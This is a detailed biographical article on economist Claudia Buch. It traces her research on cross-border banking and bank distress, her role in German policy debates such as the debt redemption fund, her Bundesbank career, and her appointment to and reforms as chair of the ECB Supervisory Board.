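# Claudia Buch: from academic economist to Chair of the ECB Supervisory Board

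## Economics training and research on international banking, 1985–2013

Claudia Buch is a German economist who has chaired the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), which oversees the euro area's largest banks, since January 2024. She joined the board from the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, where she had been Vice-President since May 2014. Before that, she spent more than twenty years in research, much of it on why banks lend abroad and how trouble at one bank spreads to others.

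### Bank supervision and the ECB

Supervisors examine individual banks to assess how likely borrowers are to repay and whether the bank could absorb the losses if many did not. If they are concerned, they can demand more capital, restrict the bank's business or, as a last resort, withdraw its licence. The ECB is responsible for both supervision and monetary policy, a separate task in which it sets interest rates for the whole economy to keep prices stable.

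Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners or from profits it has kept, not a store of cash. Suppose a bank has €100 of loans, funded by €90 of deposits and other debt and €10 of capital. If it loses €4 on the loans, the owners bear the loss and depositors lose nothing. If it loses €12, it cannot pay everyone it owes. Supervisors usually measure capital against risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe bond. The CET1 ratio is Common Equity Tier 1, the kind of capital that best absorbs losses, divided by risk-weighted assets.

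Capital also matters to people who have no account at the bank. If the bank in the example loses €1 and wants to keep capital at 10% of its loans, it has to cut its lending from €100 to €90. In practice, banks cut lending by less, with estimates ranging from about 50 cents to €5 for each euro of capital lost.

The ECB shares bank supervision with national authorities in the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), which covers the euro area and other participating countries. It directly supervises about 110 "significant institutions", banks considered large or important enough, while national authorities supervise smaller ones. The Supervisory Board meets twice a month. It consists of a chair, a vice-chair from the ECB's Executive Board, four ECB representatives and the representatives of the national authorities. The chair serves a single five-year term. Formally, the board only drafts decisions,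 which take effect unless the Governing Council, the ECB body that also sets interest rates, objects.

### Bonn, Wisconsin and Kiel

Buch studied economics at the University of Bonn from 1985 and took her Diplom, the equivalent of a master's degree, in 1991. The ECB's *Claudia Buch* page, her official CV, also lists a Master of Business Administration from the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire in 1989. In 1991 she joined the advanced studies programme of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, and she stayed on as a researcher from 1992. She headed the institute's group on economic reforms in Central and Eastern Europe in 1996–1997 and its group on financial markets from 1998 to 2003. According to her own CV (Buch, 2014), her title in the financial markets post changed in 2001 from head of a research group to head of a research area. The University of Kiel awarded her a doctorate in 1996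 and the habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in 2002.

Buch arrived in Kiel when the formerly socialist countries were trying to build commercial banking almost from nothing. Under central planning, state banks had passed money to firms according to the plan and had little reason to check whether the firms could repay it. *An Institutional Approach to Banking Reform in Eastern Europe* (Buch, 1993) covered Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Her doctoral thesis took the subject further. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Claudia Maria Buch*, it was titled *Creating Efficient Banking Systems: Theory and Evidence from Eastern Europe* and supervised by the economist Horst Siebert.

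Buch published her thesis as a book, *Creating efficient banking systems* (Buch, 1996), in the year she received her doctorate. It first covered the wider economy, with sections on saving and investment, the fight against inflation and the state of public finances. It then turned to banks and their non-performing loans, on which the borrower has stopped paying or is unlikely to repay in full. These loans were a problem for reform as well as for the banks' accounts. A bank that carries bad debts from old state firms has a motive to keep lending to them, because cutting them off would reveal the loss. The book also covered deposit insurance, bank regulation, the entry of new banks and the role of banks in restructuring firms.

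Buch's main argument in *Creating Efficient Banking Systems*, according to the publisher's description, was that financial liberalisation needs supporting policies, both for the economy at large and for individual banks and firms. Most governments had launched these reforms only gradually, and the resulting gaps tended to delay the admission of foreign banks and the privatisation of domestic ones. Her evidence came from the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Estonia. She kept working on the region after her doctorate, publishing a 1997 article on why Central and Eastern Europe could benefit from opening up to foreign banks and a 1999 article with R.P. Heinrich on Russia's banking crisis.

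By then her research had turned mainly to Western markets. The ECB's CV gives no title for her habilitation, but her main book from the Kiel years appeared two years after it. Buch (2004), *Globalization of Financial Markets*, set out to reconcile the assumption in public debate that capital moves freely between countries with ample evidence that national borders still held it back. Her own CV lists a 2004 volume in the same Kiel series, apparently the same book, as *Segmentation of Financial Markets*, which arguably describes its argument better. The central chapters weigh information costs against regulation as causes of that segmentation. The difference matters for policy because governments can abolish a rule that keeps foreign banks out, but they can do much less about a Frankfurt lender's lack of knowledge about borrowers in Lisbon.

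Buch used Europe as her test case because the EU had already removed many of the rules. In a Kiel working paper on cross-border banking, she noted that financial systems had become more open but that bilateral financial links among EU countries remained relatively small, except for German banks' claims on a number of smaller countries.

### Does distance still matter to banks?

The "gravity" equation, which predicts that trade between two countries rises with their size and falls with the distance between them, also predicts cross-border lending well, even though a loan costs nothing to ship. Brueggemann, Kleinert and Prieto (2011) called this success puzzling and cited Buch's work as an example. The usual explanation is that banks find it harder to judge borrowers in distant and culturally unfamiliar places. If so, cheap telephone calls, computers and the internet should have weakened the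 effect of distance.

Buch (2005), in *Distance and International Banking*, tested that prediction. An earlier version, Buch's *Distance and International Banking* (2001), which she wrote during a research stay at the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, sets out the regressions in full. The data came from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution in Basel that serves central banks and collects statistics on international lending. They covered the foreign assets and liabilities of banks from France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States in about 50 host countries from 1983 onwards. Some of the bilateral figures were unpublished. For each home country and each year, Buch estimated

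log(Xᵢⱼ) = β₀ + β₁ log(GDPCAPⱼ) + β₂ log(POPⱼ) + β₃ log(DISTᵢⱼ) + β₄ DUMFINⱼ

X is the stock of assets (or liabilities) that banks from country i hold in country j. GDPCAP is the host country's output per person, POP is its population, and DIST is the distance between the two countries. DUMFIN equals one for financial centres such as Luxembourg or Hong Kong and zero elsewhere. Because both sides are in logarithms, β₃ is an elasticity, so a value of −0.5 means that a host country 1% further away receives about 0.5% less lending.

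The sign of β₃ was not a foregone conclusion. Distant economies tend to have booms and slumps at different times, so a bank that wants to spread its risks has a reason to lend far from home. A negative coefficient means that the obstacles outweigh this advantage. The estimates were negative throughout:

| Home country of banks | Assets, 1983 | Assets, 1998 | Liabilities, 1983 | Liabilities, 1998 |
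|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −0.43 | −0.52 | −0.58 | −0.62 |
| Germany | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.73 |
| Italy | −0.82 | −0.87 | −0.76 | −1.20 |
| United Kingdom | −0.14 (not significant) | −0.35 | −0.17 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| United States | −1.32 | −1.10 | −1.65 | −0.81 |

In the 1998 figures for assets, doubling the distance to an otherwise similar country was associated with about 31% less lending by German banks and 53% less by American ones. Buch attributed the differences between countries to history. British, French and German banks had long been international or had links to former colonies, whereas Italian and American banks had kept their foreign business closer to home.

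The evidence on change over time is weaker. The distance coefficients for European banks mostly grew in size between 1983 and 1998, which would mean that distance had come to matter more, while those for American banks shrank. But none of the changes for assets was statistically significant. For liabilities, Buch could reject the hypothesis of no change only for Germany, Italy and the United States.

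When she then pooled all the years into one regression per country, the pattern changed again. The American coefficient stayed at about −1.1, while the German one shrank from −0.62 to −0.37. Buch described the coefficients for the remaining countries as very stable, although those for France (−0.36 to −0.26) and Italy (−0.80 to −0.59) also shrank by about a quarter. Tests for a stable long-run relationship between the variables, which guard against mistaking two unrelated trends for a connection, gave mixed results for France, Germany and Italy and found no such relationship for Britain and America. The claim that distance mattered a great deal is therefore much better supported than any claim about its trend. In the abstract of the 2005 article, Buch concluded only that banks held significantly lower assets in distant markets and that the importance of distance for those holdings had not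 changed.

Buch tested several explanations for why technology had not done more to reduce the effect of distance. One was the EU's single market, which made nearby lending more attractive for reasons unrelated to information. Adding a variable for EU membership accounted for part of the rise in the French and Italian distance coefficients but did not affect the British and American ones. Another explanation was trade, since banks follow their customers abroad and goods have transport costs. Adding bilateral trade left the distance effect largely unchanged except in France, where it became insignificant. This supports the explanation based on information but does not prove it.

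She also pointed to a change in who was borrowing. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, the public sector's share of international bank borrowing fell from just under 30% to around 10%, while lending to private borrowers other than banks rose. A foreign lender can judge a government more easily than a mid-sized company. Meanwhile, large, well-known borrowers were turning from banks to the bond market. Technology may have cut the cost of judging any given borrower while the mix of bank borrowers shifted towards those who were harder to judge, and the distance variable in this equation cannot separate these two effects. Buch warned against treating it as a measure of information costs alone. She returned to the question after the 2008 financial crisis, and *Changing forces of gravity* (Buch, Neugebauer and Schröder, 2013) studied how the crisis had affected international banking.

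### Tübingen and the banking granular residual

Buch became professor of international finance and macroeconomics at the University of Tübingen in 2004. In 2005 she also became scientific director of the Institute for Applied Economic Research in Tübingen, and she held both posts until 2013. She also took on a growing number of advisory posts and, from 2012, co-directed the International Banking Research Network. During these years she published on multinational firms, foreign investment and swings in employment, but banks remained her main subject. In 2008 she and Gayle DeLong published an article on whether weak supervision encourages banks to take risks.

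She was also a regular visitor to the Bundesbank's research centre. The Bundesbank kept a confidential record of which German banks had got into difficulty, which few academics could see. Blank, Buch and Neugebauer (2009) used it in *Shocks at large banks and banking sector distress* to examine whether bad news at the largest banks makes smaller banks more likely to run into trouble.

The idea came from the economist Xavier Gabaix, who had worked on non-financial firms. In an economy of N equally sized firms, each with its own good and bad years, the ups and downs largely cancel out, and the volatility of total output is that of a single firm divided by the square root of N. With 10,000 firms, it is one hundredth of a single firm's volatility. But real firm sizes roughly follow a power law, with a few giants and a great many small firms, so a bad year at a giant does not cancel out. Gabaix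 built a measure of such shocks from the 100 largest American firms and found that it explained about 40% of the variation in US output growth.

Blank and colleagues first checked that German banks have the same lopsided size distribution, and then computed the measure for the ten largest. They called it the banking granular residual:

GRₜ = Σ Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ (gᵢₜ − ḡₜ) / Σ Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁

S is a bank's size, which they measured by its total operating income in the previous year. g is the growth rate of the inverse of the bank's cost-to-income ratio, so a positive g means the bank has become more efficient. Subtracting ḡ, the simple average of g over the ten banks, removes whatever affected them all equally and leaves what was specific to each.

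An example with three banks and invented numbers shows how the formula works:

| Bank (invented) | Size S | Growth g | g minus the average of 1% | Size × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −4% | −5% | −3.0 |
| B | 30 | +2% | +1% | +0.3 |
| C | 10 | +5% | +4% | +0.4 |
| Total | 100 | | 0% | −2.3 |

The residual is −2.3 divided by 100, or −0.023. Two of the three banks did better than average, but the biggest did worse, and its size makes the result negative. If the banks were the same size, the residual would be zero, because deviations from a simple average always sum to zero. The measure therefore picks up only shocks that affect larger and smaller banks differently.

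Blank and colleagues then tested whether the residual helped to predict distress elsewhere. They used Bundesbank records for 1994–2004 to sort distress into four grades of severity. The mildest covered events that a bank had to report to the authorities, such as a fall of more than 25% in its annual operating profit or liable capital. The second was official warnings from BaFin, the German financial supervisor, and the third was direct interventions such as limits on lending or deposit-taking. The most severe was closures and rescue mergers. They ran a logit regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an event, on 27,699 yearly observations of individual banks. They controlled for capital, profitability and other features of each bank, and for growth, inflation and interest rates.

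The coefficient on the residual was −3.329, with a t-statistic of −2.41, significant at the 5% level. Distress was less common at small banks the year after large banks did well. The effect is modest. In the paper's graph the residual moves between roughly −0.06 and +0.04, and a fall from the top of that range to the bottom raises the odds of distress by about 40%. The hypothetical shock of −0.023 would raise them by 8%, taking a bank with a 2% risk of distress to just under 2.2%.

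The effect differed sharply by severity. The coefficient was −18.3 for mandatory notifications and −9.4 for official warnings, both highly significant. For interventions and closures it was small, positive and not statistically significant. Shocks at large banks therefore helped to predict which years would bring notifications and warnings, but not closures. The overall result came mainly from cooperative banks, which accounted for almost 20,000 of the observations. The estimate for savings banks had the same sign but was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect for commercial banks was not significant.

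The method also does not show how a shock travels. Small banks may have lent to large ones, or depositors may have taken bad news about one bank as bad news about all. Blank and colleagues acknowledged that their results fitted both explanations. They did find that banks with more claims on other banks were slightly less likely to get into distress, and concluded that the interbank market had worked as a cushion in those years. They had also left the head organisations of the savings and cooperative sectors out of the group of large banks, even though many small German banks probably have their closest ties to these institutions.

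Another weakness is that the residual has only one value a year, the same for every bank, so the estimate rests on about eleven values even though there are thousands of banks. If something else affected small banks in those years, and growth, inflation and interest rates do not capture it, it could be mistaken for an effect of the large banks. Blank and colleagues allowed for repeated observations of the same bank and got similar results, but that does not address shocks that all banks share in a given year. More reassuringly, the estimate kept its sign and significance when they measured shocks by growth in assets or equity instead of efficiency, and size by loans or deposits instead of income.

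The period also includes no distress at a large bank, so the study covers good and bad years at the largest banks but cannot show what happens when one fails, which was the pressing question by 2009. Buch applied the approach to the wider economy, first in a 2011 article with Katja Neugebauer on bank-specific shocks and the real economy, and then in a 2013 cross-country paper on big banks and macroeconomic outcomes. Her co-authors on the 2013 paper included Franziska Bremus, then her doctoral student at Tübingen.

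## Policy advice, the Halle institute and the Bundesbank, 2008–2023

Buch began advising governments while she was a professor in Tübingen. In 2004 she joined the Academic Advisory Board of Germany's economics ministry, a group of professors who write opinions for the minister, and she chaired it from 2008 to 2012. In the second half of 2010 she sat on a finance ministry panel on how the state could end its crisis support for the financial sector. From 2011 to 2014 she was a member of the Advisory Scientific Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU set up after the 2008 crisis to monitor threats to the financial system as a whole.

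Buch was a member of the German Council of Economic Experts from March 2012 to April 2014. The Council, founded in 1963, is a panel of five economists that publishes a report on the economy every November. The government appoints the members but, as Reuters (2012) noted, does not have to follow their advice. Germans call the members the "wise men". Buch was the second woman to serve on the Council.

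### The debt redemption fund

Buch joined the German Council of Economic Experts in the middle of the euro crisis. Investors feared that some governments would default and demanded higher interest rates, which made default more likely. The American, British and Japanese central banks can lend to their governments in such a panic, but the EU treaties forbid the ECB to do so. In November 2011, four months before Buch arrived, the Council had proposed that euro area countries pool the part of their debt above 60% of output, the ceiling in EU rules, and pay it off over 20 to 25 years. *A European Redemption Pact* sets out the proposal.

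A country with annual output of €1,000 billion and debt of €900 billion, or 90% of output, keeps €600 billion as ordinary national debt and can move €300 billion into the fund. During a "roll-in phase" of up to six years, it repays its longer-term bonds as they fall due by borrowing from the fund instead of the market, until it has borrowed €300 billion. The fund raises this money by selling its own bonds, which all participating countries guarantee jointly and severally. This means that if one country fails to pay, investors can demand the full amount from any of the others. The guarantee lets the fund borrow cheaply and pass the low rate on to the countries.

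Doluca, Hübner and colleagues (2012), economists on the Council's staff, gave a formula for the repayments in *The European Redemption Pact*:

annual payment as a share of output = (fund's interest rate + 1 percentage point) × (debt transferred ÷ output at the start)

At an interest rate of 4%, the country in the example pays 5% × 30% = 1.5% of its output each year. Ignoring the gradual roll-in, it pays €15 billion in the first year, €12 billion in interest and €3 billion to reduce the debt. The payment grows with the economy. If output rises by 3% a year, as Doluca and colleagues assumed, the country repays the fund in about 23 years. It would take 41 years if the payment stayed at €15 billion.

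The fund would not have written off any debt, and each country had to repay what it had transferred. The gain for weak countries came from lower interest rates. Doluca and colleagues calculated the primary surplus, the budget surplus before interest payments, that each country would need to bring its debt down to 60% of output by 2038:

| Country | Surplus needed with the fund (% of output) | Surplus needed without it (% of output) |
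|---|---|---|
| Italy | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Spain | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Belgium | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| France | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Germany | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Netherlands | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Few countries had ever kept a primary surplus well above 4% for a decade, so Italy probably could not have sustained 7.1%. Germany and the Netherlands would have lost out because the fund's bonds would have competed with theirs, which investors were treating as a safe haven. But the estimate for Italy assumes that it would otherwise have kept paying 7% interest. If the panic had ended in some other way, most of the fund's advantage would have disappeared.

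The plan was called a pact as well as a fund because it came with conditions. Each country would have to limit its deficit by law, sign an agreement on budget cuts and economic reforms, and set aside revenue from a particular tax for its repayments. It would also pledge collateral worth 20% of the transferred debt, or €60 billion in the example. A country that broke the rules could face a higher interest rate, lose collateral or, during the roll-in phase, be expelled.

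### Buch's case for the fund and her objection to ECB bond purchases

Bofinger, Buch and colleagues (2012), the five members of the Council, argued for a revised version in *A Redemption Pact for Europe*, a column for the economics site VoxEU. They saw the crisis as at an impasse because Germany would not share liability for debt until other countries had committed themselves to reform, while those countries needed lower interest rates before reform could succeed. They argued that budget cuts alone would push those countries into recession. The pact was meant to exchange shared liability for commitments to reform, and the five warned that it would fail if governments adopted only the parts they liked. They estimated that slightly under €2.6 trillion of debt would qualify.

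They also argued that the ECB's heavy intervention to calm the markets was blurring the line between monetary policy and decisions about public money, which belong to governments. In July 2012 Buch told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that the fund was an alternative to having the ECB finance governments. She considered permanent eurobonds, which would pool debt without a time limit, conceivable in a political union but politically unrealistic. In August *Der Spiegel* quoted her warning that further purchases of government bonds would give the ECB a redistributive role for which it had neither a mandate nor democratic authority.

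The jointly guaranteed fund would also have redistributed, in much the same way as central bank bond purchases. When a central bank buys a weak government's bonds, it lowers that government's borrowing costs and takes on a risk that ultimately falls on taxpayers in all member countries. Buch objected to the ECB making that decision. National parliaments would have had to approve the fund and could have attached conditions to it, whereas the ECB's Governing Council is independent of them by design.

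The ECB announced a bond-buying programme, Outright Monetary Transactions, in September 2012. Its president, Mario Draghi, said the programme was strictly within the ECB's mandate and would provide a backstop against investors' "unfounded fears" about the euro's survival, as DW reported in *ECB to the rescue* (2012). The ECB argued that the purchases were monetary policy because these fears were keeping its interest rate cuts from reaching firms and households in the countries concerned. It would buy a country's bonds only after the country had asked one of the euro area's rescue funds for help, and would suspend purchases while it reviewed whether the country was keeping to its rescue programme. According to a statement by the Bundesbank (2012), the Governing Council had sole discretion over whether to start, continue or stop buying.

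Jens Weidmann, the Bundesbank's president, voted against the programme. The announcement alone had brought interest rates down, and the ECB had still not bought any bonds under the programme when DW looked back on it in *Tricky bond-buying scheme*. In a press release in November 2012, the German Council of Economic Experts, with Buch as a member, acknowledged that the euro area's greater stability was mainly due to the ECB, but repeated its complaint about the blurred boundary. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the programme was within the ECB's mandate. The ruling went against the legal part of Buch's objection but did not settle whether an unelected body should take such risks.

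### Why governments did not adopt the fund

According to Agence Europe's *Bundesbank opposes redemption fund idea* (2012), the German government opposed the fund because it saw too little assurance that countries would repay, and the Bundesbank, where Buch would become vice-president two years later, rejected it for the same reason in June 2012. The Bundesbank also feared that even partial pooling would weaken countries' incentive to put their finances in order. However, Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, noted that the German government's economic report for 2012 mentioned the pact as a possibility if existing measures proved inadequate.

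Criticism also came from the left. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Eurobills* (2013) argued that the conditions would spread austerity, including weaker labour laws and cuts in social spending, to more countries. The organisation, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, was responding to a new European Commission expert group on the fund and on "eurobills", a proposal for joint short-term debt. It complained that the group's members were too close to banks and business and shared the Commission's economic outlook.

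Buch was one of the original members in July 2013 but resigned for personal reasons before the group reported in March 2014, so its conclusions cannot be attributed to her. The *Final Report* (Tumpel-Gugerell, Bénassy-Quéré et al., 2014) neither endorsed nor rejected the fund. The members agreed that it could do much to reduce excess debt if it worked as planned. But a joint and several guarantee would require a change to the EU treaties and leave each participant theoretically liable for up to €2.85 trillion, more than Germany's output in 2012. The existing treaties might allow a fund in which each country guaranteed only its own share, but such a fund would have a lower credit rating and save indebted countries less money.

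Several safeguards also looked weaker on inspection. Central banks could not pledge their reserves as collateral, because the treaties forbid them to finance governments, and it was doubtful whether governments had enough other assets. Some countries would have had to set aside up to a third of their revenue from indirect taxes. After the roll-in phase, nobody could expel a country that broke the rules, which would give that country leverage over the others.

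Tumpel-Gugerell and colleagues also examined smaller versions of the fund. The country in the example would transfer €150 billion instead of €300 billion if countries pooled only debt above 75% of output, and €200 billion if every country transferred debt worth 20% of its output. The second version would treat countries more equally but leave some with large debts at the end. The group suggested it might be prudent to see how the EU's new budget rules worked before deciding on any joint debt. Benjamin Fox wrote in *EUobserver* that the report "effectively kills off" the fund for the near future, and governments never set it up.

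### Halle and the appointment to the Bundesbank

Buch left Tübingen in 2013 to become president of the Halle Institute for Economic Research and professor of economics in nearby Magdeburg. The institute, founded in 1992, at first focused on eastern Germany's move from central planning to a market economy, a subject close to her early work in Kiel. It also studies growth, productivity and financial markets, and produces economic forecasts. She took over in June, according to Central Banking's *Bundesbank board approves Claudia Buch for vice-president*, and left the following spring. Eleven months gave her little time to change the institute, so her presidency is better seen as a brief stop between Tübingen and the Bundesbank than as a period of reform.

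In December 2013 Jörg Asmussen announced that he was leaving the ECB's Executive Board for a post in the German government. The Irish Times, in *Sabine Lautenschläger likely to succeed Jörg Asmussen at European Central Bank*, named Buch as a possible replacement, but the seat went to the favourite, Lautenschläger, whose move left the vice-presidency of the Bundesbank vacant.

Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats and their coalition partners, the Social Democrats, disagreed over who should become vice-president of the Bundesbank. The Social Democratic leader, Sigmar Gabriel, reportedly wanted Joachim Nagel, who was already on the bank's board. When the government nominated Buch in February 2014, *Der Spiegel* and other German media treated it as a victory for Merkel and her finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble. The law requires the government to consult the Bundesbank's board, which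 raised no objections, according to the Bundesbank's *Consultation regarding the nomination of Professor Claudia M Buch*. The rivalry does not seem to have done lasting damage. Nagel was president of the Bundesbank when the board endorsed Buch for a second eight-year term, and the Bundesbank quoted him thanking her for "excellent work".

Buch took office in May 2014 with responsibility for financial stability, statistics and internal audit, while banking supervision went to another board member, Andreas Dombret. This division matters for her later career because supervisors examine banks one by one, whereas financial stability staff assess whether many banks are exposed to the same danger, such as a fall in house prices, and what would happen if they all cut lending at once. Buch also accompanied Weidmann to meetings of the ECB's Governing Council and sat on the German Financial Stability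 Committee, in which the finance ministry, BaFin and the Bundesbank discuss risks to the system. From 2020 to 2021 she led a European Systemic Risk Board working group on what governments' pandemic support for firms and households meant for financial stability.

### The International Banking Research Network

Limited data had repeatedly hindered Buch's research. The country totals she had used in her work on distance cannot show how individual banks behave, and central banks do not normally share their confidential records. The International Banking Research Network, which she co-directed from 2012 to 2023, offered a way around these limits.

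The researchers first agree on a question and a regression. Each central bank then runs it on its own confidential data and shares the estimated coefficients, while the data stay where they are. In simplified form, a typical regression is

growth in lending = a + b × policy + c × feature + d × (policy × feature) + other factors

"Policy" might be a tightening of bank rules in another country, and "feature" might be the bank's capital ratio. The coefficient d then measures how the policy's effect varies with the bank's capital ratio. If tighter rules abroad reduce lending but d is positive, banks with more capital cut lending less. Finally, the coordinators compare the coefficients from all the countries.

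One project examined whether tighter bank rules in one country also affect lending elsewhere. Fifteen central banks took part, along with the ECB and the Bank for International Settlements. Buch and her co-director, Linda Goldberg of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported in 2017 that rules sometimes affected lending across borders but that the average effect on loan growth was not large. Effects varied with the type of rule and with each bank's finances and business model, so a small average can conceal large effects in opposite directions that would not show up in country totals.

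A drawback of the method is that nobody can combine the individual records into one dataset. Central banks also define and collect their data differently, so when the German and French coefficients differ, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is the banks' behavior or the data.

### Evaluating the too-big-to-fail reforms

From 2019 to 2020 Buch chaired a working group of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies. The group examined whether the rules adopted after 2008 had made it possible for very large banks to fail without a public rescue. If creditors expect a rescue, they lend to a big bank too cheaply because taxpayers carry part of the risk, and this gives the bank an incentive to grow and take excessive risks.

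The reforms required the world's most important banks, 30 of them at the time of the evaluation, to hold extra capital, mostly between 1% and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. These banks also needed bonds that the authorities can write down or turn into shares to absorb losses. Capital and these bonds together had to reach at least 16% of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022, with the extra capital on top. Suppose a bank with €100 of risk-weighted assets has €10 of capital and €8 of such bonds, and loses €14. The owners lose everything, the bondholders lose €4, and their other €4 becomes the capital of the reorganised bank. Depositors lose nothing and the state does not have to pay. Governments also gave authorities new legal powers to take over failing banks, and banks had to plan for their own failure.

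The working group compared large banks before and after the reforms, and also compared them with smaller banks that did not face the same rules. It used market prices to estimate how much less large banks paid to borrow because investors expected a rescue. It also scored countries on how far they had put the new legal powers in place, to test whether this advantage shrank more where reform had gone further.

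The FSB published the results for consultation in June 2020 and in final form in 2021. It concluded that large banks had become stronger and easier to wind up, and that the benefits of the reforms clearly exceeded their costs. Total credit had not fallen, partly because other banks had lent more where the largest lent less. But the advantage in borrowing costs had not disappeared, and governments had continued to support some failing banks, especially smaller ones. The authorities also knew too little about who held the loss-absorbing bonds, which were meant to contain a bank's failure but could spread it if other banks held them.

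It is hard to know how much these rules contributed to the improvement. They coincided with higher capital requirements for all banks, very low interest rates and an economic recovery, and comparing large banks with small ones only partly separates these influences. The FSB was also judging reforms that it had helped to design. No very large bank failed during the period Buch was examining, which was also true of her earlier study of shocks at large German banks.

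Credit Suisse did so in March 2023. It was on the list of the 30 and had reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1% a few months earlier, well above its requirement. The Swiss authorities wrote off about 16 billion francs of its bonds, but instead of using the resolution plan, they arranged a takeover by UBS and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. Investors had borne some of the cost, as the reforms intended, but the state had still stepped in. Buch has continued to defend the overall verdict, pointing in *Evidence-based supervision* (2025) to a collection of studies at the Bank for International Settlements that she said showed benefits clearly outweighing costs.

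### Capital buffers and the move into supervision

At the Bundesbank, Buch argued that banks should build up capital while profits are good, so that they can absorb losses in a downturn without cutting lending. In January 2022 BaFin announced a buffer of 0.75% of risk-weighted assets in Germany and a further 2% for loans secured on homes, both applying from February 2023. German banking associations objected that the requirements would tie up capital and restrict lending when the economy needed credit. The disagreement was partly about timing, since a higher requirement can reduce lending while banks adjust to it even if, as Buch maintains, it does not do so in the long run.

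In April 2023, weeks after the rescue of Credit Suisse, Buch gave up responsibility for statistics at the Bundesbank and took charge of its banking supervision, according to the ECB. She joined the ECB's Supervisory Board the same month. After nine years at the Bundesbank, she was responsible for supervising individual banks for the first time.

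## Appointment to the ECB and reform of banking supervision, 2023–2026

Buch had sat on the Supervisory Board for about three months when the ECB put her on a shortlist of two to lead it. The other candidate was Margarita Delgado, deputy governor of the Bank of Spain. Both hoped to succeed Andrea Enria, the Italian chair whose five-year term ended in December 2023.

### A contested selection

The ECB's Governing Council proposes a chair, the European Parliament approves or rejects the proposal, and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, makes the appointment. Parliament can therefore block a candidate but not choose one. In July 2023, its economic committee questioned both candidates behind closed doors, and the committee's coordinators, who speak for the political groups, told the Governing Council that they preferred Delgado.

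Some members argued that Buch had too little experience of supervising banks. Delgado had impressed them more with her grasp of the details, according to Today in the Markets' *ECB needs more ‘critical mindset’ on banks, says Bundesbank deputy*. In a Financial Times interview that month, carried in the same article, Buch called for a "cultural change" in supervision, with more people who have a critical mindset and make sure that supervisors act. The EU's external auditor had also criticised the ECB earlier that year as too lax, especially over bad loans. Buch said that many German banks had granted long mortgages at low fixed rates and now had to pay depositors more because interest rates had risen. The Bundesbank had demanded extra capital for this risk from two-thirds of them.

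The Governing Council chose Buch by majority in a secret ballot on 13 September, according to the ECB (2023). Markus Ferber, a German conservative in the European Parliament, called her highly qualified but found it "somewhat surprising" that the ECB had passed over the committee's recommendation, Reuters reported. The liberal group, Renew Europe, also backed her but objected to the procedure. Cuena Vilches (2023), in *Vote on ECB's supervisory board*, wrote for the group that disregarding Parliament's authority should remain an exception.

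At a public hearing on 20 September, Buch answered the doubts about her experience. "I am fit for this job. Otherwise, I would not have applied," she said, as reported in Agence Europe's *Claudia Buch says she has skills and experience* (2023). She said her ten years at the Bundesbank had taught her about both individual banks and the system as a whole. By then she had been in charge of the Bundesbank's banking supervision for five months.

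Some members suspected a bargain between governments, in which a German chair would help Spain's finance minister, Nadia Calviño, become president of the European Investment Bank. Calviño got that post, though this does not prove there was a deal. Two Spanish members, Jónas Fernández and Ernest Urtasun, were the harshest critics at the hearing. Fernández questioned whether the rules allowed Buch to apply while she held a deputy's role on the monetary policy side of the ECB. She replied that she would resign from that role if appointed, to keep monetary policy and supervision separate, and declined to discuss the politics.

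The committee approved her by 29 votes to 23, with 2 abstentions, Canepa and Koranyi reported for Reuters. The full Parliament approved her on 3 October by 357 votes to 195, with 42 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *European Central Bank* (2023). The Council of the European Union appointed her on 19 October for a single term from January 2024 to the end of 2028.

### The annual review and its reform

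The Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP) is the ECB's regular assessment of each bank. A team from the ECB and the national authorities examines whether the bank's business can stay profitable, how well its managers run it, and whether it has enough capital and liquid assets for the risks it takes. The team scores the bank from 1 (best) to 4, tells it which weaknesses to fix, and proposes how much capital it should hold the following year. The average score improved from 2.6 in 2024 to 2.5 in 2025, according to the ECB (2025).

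The table shows the layers of a capital target for a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. All the amounts except the general minimum are invented, but together they add up to 11.2%, the overall CET1 figure for 2026.

| Layer | Who sets it | CET1 capital (€ billion) | If the bank falls below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General minimum (Pillar 1) | EU law | 4.5 | It may lose its licence |
| Pillar 2 requirement | ECB, for this bank | 1.3 | It breaks a binding rule |
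| Buffers | EU law and national authorities | 4.2 | Automatic limits on dividends and bonuses |
| Pillar 2 guidance | ECB, for this bank | 1.2 | No automatic penalty, but supervisors respond |
| Total | | 11.2 | |

With €10.5 billion of capital, this bank would miss its guidance but could still pay dividends freely. Below €10 billion, the automatic limits would apply.

Buch's reform of the SREP built on recommendations made in 2023, before she took office, by an independent expert group commissioned by the ECB. The ECB decided on the reform in 2024, her first year, and planned to complete it in 2026. Supervisory teams used to spend much of their time on a full review every year. They now plan over several years and can, for example, look at a bank's stable mortgage business less often and spend the time on a weakness elsewhere. The reform is also meant to deliver decisions earlier, keep methods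 stable from year to year and make supervisors quicker to escalate when a bank leaves a serious fault uncorrected.

The ECB also introduced a new method for setting Pillar 2 requirements in 2026, partly to avoid making banks hold capital twice for the same risk. Suppose the bank in the table uses its own model to calculate its risk-weighted assets, and supervisors, who find the model too optimistic, add €0.5 billion to its Pillar 2 requirement. The EU then introduces an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own model can lower its risk-weighted assets. The bank's risk-weighted assets rise to €110 billion, which adds €0.45 billion to its general minimum because of the same flaw. The new method helps supervisors spot such overlaps and reduce the Pillar 2 requirement accordingly, while still leaving room for their judgement.

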